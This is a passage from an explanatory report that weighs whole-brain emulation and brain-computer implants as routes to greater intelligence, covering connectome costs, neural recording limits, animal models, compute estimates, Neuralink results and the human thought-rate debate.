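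Tracing has been the most expensive step. Software follows each cell through the images, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct the errors. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has many more branches. Reviewers of the human sample spent over 3.5 hours on each cell, even though the sample was a slab 170 micrometres thick that contained only part of most cells. At 3.5 hours each, reviewing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

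Better software is quickly reducing this work. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, was trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognise realistic shapes, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible one. Schons says that it reduces human proofreading about eightyfold and processes 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, instead makes neurons easier to tell apart, using viruses to give each cell its own combination of up to 18 proteins, which works like a coloured barcode. In a small block of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with these barcodes as with single-colour labels.

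Schons reports that many experts expect software to take over nearly all proofreading soon. That looks plausible for a mouse brain. At PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading one would take about 6.5 million hours, or roughly 3,300 working years if people did all of it. A human brain would take 18 billion hours, or about nine million working years, so it would need software that is thousands of times better than a mouse brain requires and that hardly ever needs human correction.

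### Wiring maps have outgrown recordings of activity

Even with a complete wiring diagram, modellers would need recordings from living neurons to determine how the brain's activity changes over time. In a large brain, those recordings cover a much smaller share of the neurons than researchers could hope to map. The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, describe the state of the field in late 2025.

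| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to the synapse | Single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half, for minutes at a time |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing not yet fully checked | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, in a male and a female | Those in roughly the upper third of the brain, about ten times a second |
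| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with few cells fully checked | About 1 million, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 cells fully checked | About 100, for 10 to 20 minutes |

A team with enough money can image preserved brain tissue for years on as many microscopes as it can buy, but it can record neural activity only while the animal is alive. The recording methods that cover the most neurons make active cells glow. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and the glow fades too slowly to show every spike. Electrodes detect every spike from the neurons next to them, but they reach very few neurons. Neuralink's implant, which patients use to control a cursor, has only 1,024 electrodes.

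Schons calculates that a device would have to take 17.2 trillion measurements a second to track every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second. The largest mouse recordings take about two million, too few by a factor of nearly nine million. According to the three-page overview, recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, a rate that would close the gap in about a century. Zanichelli and colleagues find faster growth since 2008, about a hundredfold in total, which would close it in sixty years. Both extrapolations are probably too optimistic because neither accounts for light scattering.

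Experiments on the worm show how much a wiring diagram can miss. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

Recording a brain's activity doesn't solve this either, because two neurons that fire together may be driving each other or responding to a third, and many different sets of synaptic strengths can produce the same activity. Researchers have to turn particular neurons on or off and see what changes. A fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but Pospisil and colleagues (2024) point out that only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. If neurons that don't share a synapse have no direct effect on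 each other, researchers can skip those pairs, which leaves about two million. The worm results cast doubt on that assumption, but worms rely unusually heavily on signals outside synapses, so flies may be easier.

Nobody expects to test or record every neuron in a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues favour studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then inferring the behaviour of mammalian neurons from scans of their structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. A good early test is under way in zebrafish. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Once they have traced the neurons, which Schons expected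 to happen in 2026, anyone can try to predict the recorded activity from the wiring. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

### What the animal models can do

The most complete model of the worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each with up to 14 types of ion channel, and drives a soft body with 96 muscles through simulated fluid. The body's movement changes what the sensory neurons receive. The model worm finds its way to a chemical source by crawling in a zigzag, as real worms do.

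This is an impressive result, but a lot of the model comes from fitting. The team checked its model neurons against electrical measurements for only five cells and extended the results to others with similar functions. It then used an optimisation program to adjust the synapses until the overall activity resembled recordings. So far, the model can only crawl in a zigzag. It lacks the chemicals that carried many of the signals in Randi's experiments, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn that a smell means food, as real worms can.

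The fruit fly model needed much less fitting. Shiu and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of more than 127,000 neurons from the fly connectome and treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The connectome gave the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and earlier work predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The team fitted only the strength of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the model. They chose a value at which strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons drove a neuron controlling a feeding muscle to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

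The model then predicted which neurons would respond to different tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and which ones the fly needed to feed or groom. Of the 164 predictions the team could compare with experiments, 91% were correct. The model had only one fitted number, so this accuracy can't be the result of endless adjustment. This result is the best evidence so far that wiring alone determines much of what some circuits do.

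Feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, though, with few steps between the sense organ and the muscle. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, whereas a real brain is always active, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no whole-fly model with realistic background activity. The model also lacks the electrical junctions between neurons, most effects of neuromodulators, and any kind of learning. Schons points out that the model doesn't fly, socialise or sing. A fly's brain produces these behaviours by combining many circuits over time, and errors that don't affect a reflex could seriously disrupt them.

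Shiu's model has no body, but other groups have built virtual flies. The body in the NeuroMechFly project walks, grooms and follows scents, and its 2024 version uses a model derived from the connectome for part of its vision. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) made a fly that walks and flies much like a real one, with rapid turns, under the control of an artificial neural network trained on recorded movements. This network contains no fly wiring. Lifelike movement is therefore very weak evidence for an emulation, and a video of a connectome model walking in a virtual body means little unless its makers explain how much of the walking comes from the connectome. Silencing the same neurons in the model and in real flies would be a better test. Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 report and, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose, owns equity in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation, so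 the report is not a wholly independent assessment of this work.

Work on the zebrafish larva started from recordings because nobody had a finished connectome. One model, simZFish, uses the visual motion of its surroundings to hold its position in flowing water, both in simulation and in a physical robot. It is based on recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish, but each of its units stands for a whole group of neurons, so it falls well short of an emulation. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) instead used wiring to model a circuit of about 3,000 neurons that helps hold the eyes still. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons follow eye position in 20 others. This is encouraging for researchers who have to combine data from several animals.

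No model of a mouse brain reproduces the animal's behaviour. The Allen Institute has modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, whose responses to moving stripes resemble those of real cells. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses of rat cortex. It had no connectome, so it placed synapses where the branches of model neurons came close together, then removed some until their numbers looked realistic. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a brain wired correctly "in the statistical sense" is not the same as one wired from measurements. The objection matters because a memory presumably depends on which particular neurons connect, and no statistical rule would recover that.

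### Why update rules are the least known part

Researchers know the basic equations for how a signal travels through a neuron, but they know far less about plasticity, such as how a synapse changes over a day. The online summary omits plasticity from its minimum requirements for an emulation, while Schons includes it in his list of what any viable emulation must have. He notes that no existing model has everything on that list.

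The main obstacle is that nobody can watch synapses change on the necessary scale. A scan that shows every synapse destroys the brain, so it captures only one moment, while an update rule describes how synapses change from one moment to the next. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one doesn't easily solve this, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A researcher would have to work out whether a difference was a memory or ordinary variation.

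Recordings of living brains capture activity over time, but not for long enough. In every species, they are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's lifespan. One team recorded from flies for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week, more than 15 hours in total, but could follow only a small number of neurons. These methods also record only a neuron's activity, not the strength of its synapses.

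The slower changes also involve more of the cell. A zebrafish larva gradually learns not to startle at a harmless stimulus. The short-term form of this learning can fade without a lasting trace, but the long-term form requires cells to make new proteins. A model that describes neurons only by their voltages and synaptic strengths can't represent this process. Modellers do have simpler rules, such as one that strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. These rules describe how neurons respond to particular patterns of stimulation in a laboratory, and it isn't clear how well they hold during a normal day.

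Researchers could do better by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, preserving them after an hour or a day and measuring what has changed. Preserving the cells kills them, so each dish would supply only one example, and human neurons take months to mature. Nobody knows whether researchers would need a million examples or a billion.

Mistakes in update rules are also likely to do more damage than mistakes in forward dynamics. The error may stay small if a model neuron fires slightly too often, but if its synapses grow slightly too easily, each change alters the activity that causes the next one. After a few simulated weeks, the network may be far from any state a real brain could reach. A modeller would also have to correctly reproduce the mechanisms that keep a real brain's activity in a healthy range.

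An emulation couldn't learn a job without update rules, but there are two reasons for some optimism. First, the rules are probably much the same from one person to the next, so researchers would have to find them only once, even though they would have to scan every new brain. Second, the rules may not need to be exact. Hanson's argument from drugs applies here too, because people keep learning when they are tired, ill or on medication.

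### Simulations the size of a human brain

Researchers have already run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, which can make emulation look much closer than it is. In 2021 a Japanese team used a supercomputer with 82,944 processors to simulate 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. In a test of an eye-movement reflex, the firing of some of its cells stayed within the range seen in animals.

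In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons in the human brain on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, so it took about ten hours to run. The GPUs spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

The group had no human connectome, so it extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI can show the large bundles of fibres between regions but not individual neurons or synapses. To fit the model on the machine, the group also cut the number of synapses to about 600 per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The result shows that a supercomputer can keep track of 86 billion simple units, and it helps show where the hardware slows down. The model has as many neurons as a human brain, but it doesn't reproduce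 any person's wiring, so it contains nothing that a particular person knows.

Checking such a model would be hard even if the wiring were right. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard tests, and they want models to match recorded activity, behaviour and the effects of stimulating or silencing neurons. Researchers can test all three in a fly. In people, they can record about a hundred neurons at once during surgery, and they have no safe way to switch off a chosen cell. That leaves mostly behaviour, which a good simulation could match without being an emulation. Confidence in a human emulation would have to come mostly from the same methods having worked on a mouse and perhaps a monkey.

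### What the scan would cost

A rough price for a human connectome is the cost of mapping one neuron multiplied by 86 billion, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which neuron's cost is used.

| Cost per neuron | What the figure refers to | Cost for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | The first worm connectome, in today's money | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone for rodents | $86 trillion |
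| $100 | Recent projects on small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projected cost by 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | What a $1 billion project could afford | $860 million |

The $8.6 trillion estimate for a human brain assumes $100 per neuron, which is misleadingly low. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's but 30 million times the volume, so there is about 50 times as much tissue to image per neuron. If cost followed volume, the total would be more than $400 trillion. However, most of the money has gone on proofreading. If software could do that for almost nothing, the main remaining costs would be microscopes, chemicals and storage, whose unit prices fall as a project gets larger.

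The projection of $1 per neuron by 2030 assumes something of this kind, because the past trend would not reach $1 by then. From the worm connectome in 1986 to recent projects at about $100, the cost per neuron has halved roughly every five years. At that pace, it would take nearly 70 years to fall from $100 to one cent.

Schons bases his estimate on the mouse instead. If software takes over the proofreading, he expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars. Multiplying by about 1,000 gives roughly $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one, since later projects could reuse the microscopes. This seems the most reasonable of the estimates, but it depends on almost fully automated proofreading, which nobody has yet shown on a whole mammalian brain. A scan that needed several rounds of labelling to capture enough proteins would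 take more microscope time and cost more.

### What it would take to run

The computing estimate is less alarming. In the online summary, Zanichelli and colleagues put a human-scale model running in real time at about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. A more exact version, for neurons divided into five compartments, comes to 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ordinary 32-bit operations per second. The sum is then

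(1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ÷ (6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 209,000 chips.

If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the emulation would cost about $420,000 per simulated hour. This assumes that five compartments give enough detail, that every chip runs at full speed, and that the program updates every synapse at every step, even if nothing has happened there.

Dropping that last assumption reduces the computation the most. Nearly all of the 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations simulate synapses, and neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second. If each time step is a tenth of a millisecond, a synapse receives a new spike in only a few of the 10,000 steps each second. A program that updated each synapse only when a spike arrived could avoid most of the operations.

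Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to store every synapse even when it is idle. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 1 to 3 petabytes would take between 12,500 and 37,500 of them. Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs falls in this range, and renting that many at the same rate would cost $40,000 an hour. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would reduce the number to between 3,500 and 10,400. As in the Fudan simulation, the chips might still spend much of their time waiting for one another.

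Other changes raise the number. Update rules would add computation at every active synapse and more values to store for each one. The level of detail matters most. With the figures in the 2008 roadmap, a spiking network would need about 15,000 H100s, while a model with full electrophysiology, at 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, would need about 150 million. If emulation turns out to require modeling proteins or single molecules, no foreseeable computer would be enough.

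The costs of the scan and the chips don't include the experiments needed to determine the forward dynamics and update rules. Schons estimates that the whole route would cost about $1 billion for a first convincing mouse emulation and tens of billions for a first human one, possibly by the late 2040s, though he says the costs could easily be ten times higher. His human estimate is lower than his extrapolated cost for the connectome alone, so he must be assuming that scanning will get much cheaper. He also expects the first human model to combine data from many people, without the memories or personality of any one of them. Such a species-generic emulation could still provide machine intelligence if it were able to learn.

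## Would a faster connection to a computer make a person more intelligent?

A faster connection would probably make a healthy person only a little more capable, because deciding what to type usually takes longer than typing it. For someone who can't move or speak, the same connection can restore a large part of ordinary life, and almost everything implants have achieved so far is of this kind. The hybrid claim requires much more, that a person with an implant can do things the same person cannot do with a screen and keyboard.

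### What implants do now

Many of the newest figures come from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that 21 people had the company's implant in January 2026. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the company said in November that it had worked with more than 30 people and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a trial called LINK. LINK is a pivotal trial, the kind whose results a company can use to seek permission to sell a device. The implant is still experimental.

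*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) reports that long-term implants pick up about one distinguishable neuron per electrode on average. The 1,024 electrodes of Neuralink's device therefore reach roughly a thousand neurons at best.

Engineers usually score cursor control in bits per second. In a typical test, the participant clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up, and the score subtracts wrong clicks from correct ones. If the grid has 900 squares, each correct click carries nearly 10 bits. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that several of its participants have matched them. The Russian report *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) gives Neuralink's record, announced in October 2026, as 11.32 bits per second, which would be slightly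 more than one correct click a second on a 900-square grid. These are the company's own figures, and typical performance would be lower than the record.

Text is slower. Neuralink's participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. In 2023, Francis Willett's team at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, at 62 words a minute. The system used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about 24% of the words she tried to say wrong. A year later, Nicholas Card's team at the University of California, Davis, reduced the error rate to about 2.5% with a vocabulary of the same size. The man who used their system conversed at about 32 words a minute.

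Neuralink is also running a speech trial, in which one participant has telephoned his wife in a synthetic voice and given instructions to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on his computer, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). The implant lets a person and an AI work together, but the company has tested these functions with only one participant and hasn't published their speed or accuracy.

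Writing into the brain is much cruder than reading from it. Electrodes in the inner ear let many deaf people follow speech. Deep brain stimulators reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and some newer ones adjust the current when they detect an abnormal rhythm. In a 2021 experiment, stimulation gave a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robotic arm, which made him better at controlling it. Restoring vision has been harder. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work on electrode arrays in the eye, every patient who had received one was still legally blind. In a 2025 trial, a newer retinal chip called PRIMA helped most participants with a form of macular degeneration to read letters again.

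None of these devices can write a fact or a skill into the brain. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why transferring a skill would be difficult even with perfect electrodes. A pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, but years of practice had fitted it to the pianist's own. Stimulation might speed up the recipient's practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

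### How a decoder works

A decoder for a cursor works roughly as follows:

1. Electrodes measure the voltage in the surrounding tissue, often 10,000 to 40,000 times a second if engineers want to tell neurons apart by the shapes of their spikes.
2. A filter removes the slower changes in voltage, and software marks each remaining pulse that is large enough to be a spike from a nearby neuron.
3. The software counts the spikes on each electrode in short intervals, perhaps a fiftieth of a second long. The recorded activity in each interval is now a list of about a thousand small numbers.
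4. To calibrate the system, engineers ask the participant to try to move towards targets on a screen. They know where the targets are, so they can pair each list of counts with the movement that the participant probably intended.
5. A learning algorithm finds a rule that predicts the movements from the counts.
6. The rule then turns each new list into a movement of the cursor. The participant sees the result and corrects it, which closes the loop.

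The simplest useful rule is v = W(r − r<sub>0</sub>). Here r is the list of current firing rates, r<sub>0</sub> is the list of resting rates, W is a table of weights that the algorithm learns, and v is the cursor's velocity. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 when the participant tries to move right and 10 when she tries to move left. The algorithm will give it a weight that pushes the cursor right whenever its rate rises above 20.

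A single neuron is nearly useless. In a fiftieth of a second, this one produces 0.4 spikes on average at rest and 0.6 when the participant wants to go right, so the decoder will usually count zero or one either way. Adding up the spikes of hundreds of neurons lets the decoder detect the intention. If the neurons' random variations are independent, the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so more electrodes help, but each one helps less than the one before. Going from 1,000 neurons to 2,000 removes about 30% of the error, and removing another 30% of what remains takes 2,000 more.

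Speech decoders usually add a language model. A neural network estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make, and the language model picks the most likely words that fit those sounds. The language model corrects many mistakes, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that the person didn't intend.

Decoders also go out of date, because electrodes shift slightly and neurons change how they fire. Neuralink has tried to slow this by training networks on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. It says decoders built on these networks can last for weeks instead of days, and some participants now calibrate for 10 minutes a week, down from 10 minutes a day. In one experiment, the company moved a model from one participant to another and left 99% of its settings unchanged. The model still beat the second person's existing decoder, according to The News International's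 *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, so different people's motor signals must have a good deal in common.

### Why it is hard to read many more neurons

Marblestone and colleagues worked out what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. An electrode's reach is the first constraint. The voltage from a spike falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 28 micrometres of distance, so if a neuron right next to the electrode produces a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, the electrode can detect neurons up to

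28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres away.

Making the signal ten times clearer extends the range only to about 190 micrometres. At a range of 130 micrometres, around 130,000 electrodes would cover the mouse brain, but each would pick up about 800 neurons with overlapping spikes. The software of 2013 could separate at most about 10 neurons per electrode, so the mouse brain would need 7.5 million electrodes. Marblestone and colleagues put the limit for better software at roughly 100 neurons per electrode, which would still require 750,000 electrodes. At the same ratios, a human brain would need 8.6 billion electrodes with the software of 2013 and 860 million at the limit.

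Those electrodes and their wires would have to fit without damaging the tissue. As a first guess, Marblestone and colleagues assume that an implant can safely displace 1% of the brain's volume. In a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, that is 12 cubic centimetres for the whole implant. If each of the 8.6 billion electrodes needed a wire 3 centimetres long, the wires could be only about a quarter of a micrometre thick. Even 860 million wires of that length would have to be less than a micrometre thick. The electrodes that researchers had implanted in monkeys were 50 micrometres across.

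Besides the damage caused by their volume, electrodes can cut blood vessels during insertion, and scar tissue can form around them afterwards. Some threads may also move, as when part of the first Neuralink patient's implant pulled back from the brain. Neuralink says that it then changed its procedure and that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

Engineers could avoid long wires by putting tiny wireless recorders throughout the brain, but electronics produce heat. Marblestone and colleagues set the limit at a rise of 2°C, which allows the recorders in a mouse brain about 40 milliwatts. The brain itself uses about 15 milliwatts. To stay within the limit, the recorders would have had to be 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than the electronics of 2013. Sending the data out by radio would also take too much power. Infrared light or ultrasound looked more promising, because many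 channels could operate side by side.

Past progress gives another way to judge the distance. Marblestone and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once with wired electrodes had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. Going from 1,000 neurons to 86 billion means multiplying by 86 million, or

log<sub>2</sub>(86,000,000) ≈ 26.4 doublings.

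At seven years per doubling, this takes about 185 years. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of a hundredfold growth in recording capacity since 2008 implies a doubling about every two and a half years, which shortens the time to just under 70 years. But that growth includes gains from methods that make animals' neurons glow, and electrodes in people may not improve as fast. Both calculations assume that engineers will overcome the limits on heat and volume.

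A useful interface needs far fewer than 86 billion neurons, though. About a thousand electrodes are already enough to move a cursor as fast as a hand does. Reaching a million neurons would take only ten doublings, or 70 years at the old rate and about 26 at the new one. Jiang expects richer recordings to make decoders more reliable and to let people control force, grip and several joints at once. These would be large improvements for someone with a robotic arm, but they wouldn't obviously make anyone better at mathematics.

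### Bostrom's case against implants

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that enhancing healthy people is likely to be far harder than treating patients. Surgery to implant electrodes can cause infection and bleeding, and the electrodes can move. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A patient may reasonably accept such risks to regain speech, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit. Bostrom thought people could get most of the benefits by using a computer outside the body.

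He also pointed out that the brain already has an excellent input channel. He estimated that the retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from this input. Zheng and Meister give a figure of up to 100 million bits per second for the optic nerve, while *The restless brain* gives about a million, of which only 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex. An implant that bypassed the eye would have to outperform this channel and also do the work of the visual system it bypassed.

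Bostrom's last objection is that even if engineers built a faster connection, the extra data would do little for a person's thinking unless the parts of the brain that make sense of data were upgraded too. Those parts make up most of the brain, so the person would need a "whole brain prosthesis". That would be a human-level AI, and anyone who had one could run it on an ordinary computer without surgery.

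The surgical objection may weaken with time. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events related to its device, although a few dozen volunteers are too few to reveal rare complications. The objection about the senses still looks right for input. The argument that an implant would ultimately have to be a whole brain prosthesis depends on where the bottleneck is. If one small circuit limited the speed of thought, engineers might be able to assist that circuit and leave the rest alone. Zheng and Meister note that a realistic model of simple decisions needs only about 2,000 neurons, so it's puzzling that people can't make many decisions at once. But they know of no convincing proposal for what the limiting circuit is, so an engineer who wanted to speed up thought wouldn't yet know where to put the electrodes.

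Bostrom also doubted that one brain could download thoughts from another. According to *SRG 4*, he argued that each brain represents concepts in its own way. Neuralink's transfer of a decoder between two people does not contradict this, because the decoder dealt with intended movements. Two people who want to move a cursor to the left are trying to do much the same thing with similar bodies, but no comparable similarity guarantees that their brains represent justice, or a prime number, with similar patterns of activity.

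### Do people think at ten bits a second?

Zheng and Meister's estimates suggest that an interface would be even more limited than Bostrom's argument implies. The estimates measure how many possible actions a person chooses among and how quickly, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. The approach dates from the 1950s. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Hick found in 1952 that people's reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of choices, as if they gained information at a constant rate. Fitts later found something similar for reaching towards targets.

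A fast typist can type 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so she produces about 10 bits per second. Converting text and speech from implants to bits per second in the same way allows comparison with other activities, though the figures don't account for errors.

| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
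|---|---|---|
| Handwriting through an implant | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Speech through an implant, 2.5% of words wrong | 32 words a minute | 2.7 |
| Typing through an implant | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Speech through an implant, 24% of words wrong | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Clicking with a mouse | Neuralink's average for able-bodied people | 8–10 |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
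| Clicking through an implant | Neuralink's record | 11.3 |
| Spoken narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Slow fingers might explain the typist's limit, so Zheng and Meister look for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, then spent about 7 seconds turning it. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits during the inspection, at nearly 12 bits per second. If his hands had been the main limit, turning the cube should have taken far longer than inspecting it.

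Ten bits per second is a round figure, and Zheng and Meister's own table includes higher rates, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Even 50 bits per second is a tiny fraction of what the eye takes in, or of the 86 trillion bits per second that an implant would produce if it recorded one bit per neuron every millisecond.

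Musk has said that people need a high-bandwidth interface to computers because communicating through fingers is too slow. Based on their result, Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. They call his belief that people need more bandwidth the "Musk illusion". People could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as though they have all those thoughts waiting to be communicated, but they can think only one at a time.

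Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second, set two years later, is very close to this prediction. It isn't strong confirmation, because the cursor test requires a person to notice each target and react to it before starting on the next, so the task may set the limit rather than the brain. Jiang also points out that all existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies to do ordinary tasks, so the brain may be able to form plans faster than those measurements show, though nobody has found evidence that it does.

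Other scientists mostly accept the estimate for deliberate thought. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious control, such as walking, could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). This matters less for the hybrid claim than for designing a robotic leg, since people don't solve new problems by walking. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass the speed limit on conscious thought, though he added that nobody knows why the limit exists.

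Even Matt Angle, who works at Paradromics, a company that builds high-capacity brain implants, largely accepts this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that just describing the posture of 14 groups of joints ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second, so the body can express far more than the mind seems to decide. He observes that if people act at under 100 bits per second, a 1959 telephone modem could transmit everything a person wanted to do.

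Angle defends implants with many electrodes on other grounds. Reading a slow message can still require detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also objects to judging interfaces by task performance alone. Zheng and Meister suggest that a blind person could have a computer describe the scene aloud, and that most paralysed people could direct a robot by voice. Angle agrees that these are useful, but says that people want to see their children's faces and move their own limbs. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is surely right about what patients want. These are good reasons to build better implants, but they give no grounds for expecting implants to make people more intelligent.

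### Faster output and paying patients

Supporters of interfaces can reply that Bostrom concentrated on input to the brain, when output looks like the part to improve. Information comes in through the eyes at millions of bits per second and goes out through the fingers at about ten. The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy hopes that faster interfaces will let people compete with superintelligent machines. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he argues that such machines may care as little about our rights as we do about the rights of ants, and that attempts to slow AI down will fail if even one developer refuses to cooperate.

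Output is the narrower channel, but widening it helps only if people have more to send. People who find typing too slow can already dictate, and most who switch don't become noticeably more intelligent. Neuralink's record is between 13% and 42% faster than its average for mouse users. If a researcher spends a fifth of her working day typing and clicking, an implant that reduced this time to zero would let her work at most 1.25 times as fast, even if it carried a billion bits per second.

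An interface might help more by picking up signals that people don't normally express. Jiang lists error signals, attention, fatigue and actions that a person has prepared but not yet chosen. A program that detected its user's doubt as she read a proof could expand the doubtful step before she asked. This is the most plausible way for an implant to beat a screen, because it gives the machine information that the user wouldn't have typed. But a word that is active in someone's brain may be one of several that she is about to reject. She has to confirm what she means before the system treats it as hers, which takes time. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford system that deals with this by decoding inner speech only after the user silently thinks a passphrase. The program might act on a user's doubt without confirmation, since a mistake would do little harm, but it couldn't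 safely send her emails that way.

Medical demand could keep the technology improving whether or not enhancement works. Patients have a strong reason to accept early devices, trials make surgery safer, and companies can spread the cost of better electrodes over many users. A device that began as a treatment might then become safe enough for healthy people to consider. Bostrom's objection about risk would then be much weaker, and this seems a fair criticism of any forecast based on 2014 implants.

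Medical progress doesn't answer his other objections. Doctors want implants that restore speech, movement and sensation, and most of that work aims to bring people up to the ordinary human rate. An implant that lets a paralysed person control a computer as well as anyone else helps her a great deal, but a healthy person would undergo surgery for roughly the abilities she already had.

### What happened to human-computer teams in chess

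A person working with a machine might be the most intelligent system available for some time, even if machines eventually do better alone. Chess has been the usual example. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3, apparently because the machines removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

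In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let players use any help. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs won with three ordinary ones. They were good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program to rely on when their results differed. For some years, a person and a program together could beat a program alone, which is part of what the hybrid claim requires.

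But the amateurs used keyboards and screens rather than implants, and a faster connection would probably have added little. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits, and a player can enter a move in a second or two. An implant might detect a move the player was still considering and warn her that it was a blunder. But the program would normally have examined that move already and could have shown its evaluation on the screen. The time saved would matter mainly in very fast games, where a program plays best without a human slowing it down.

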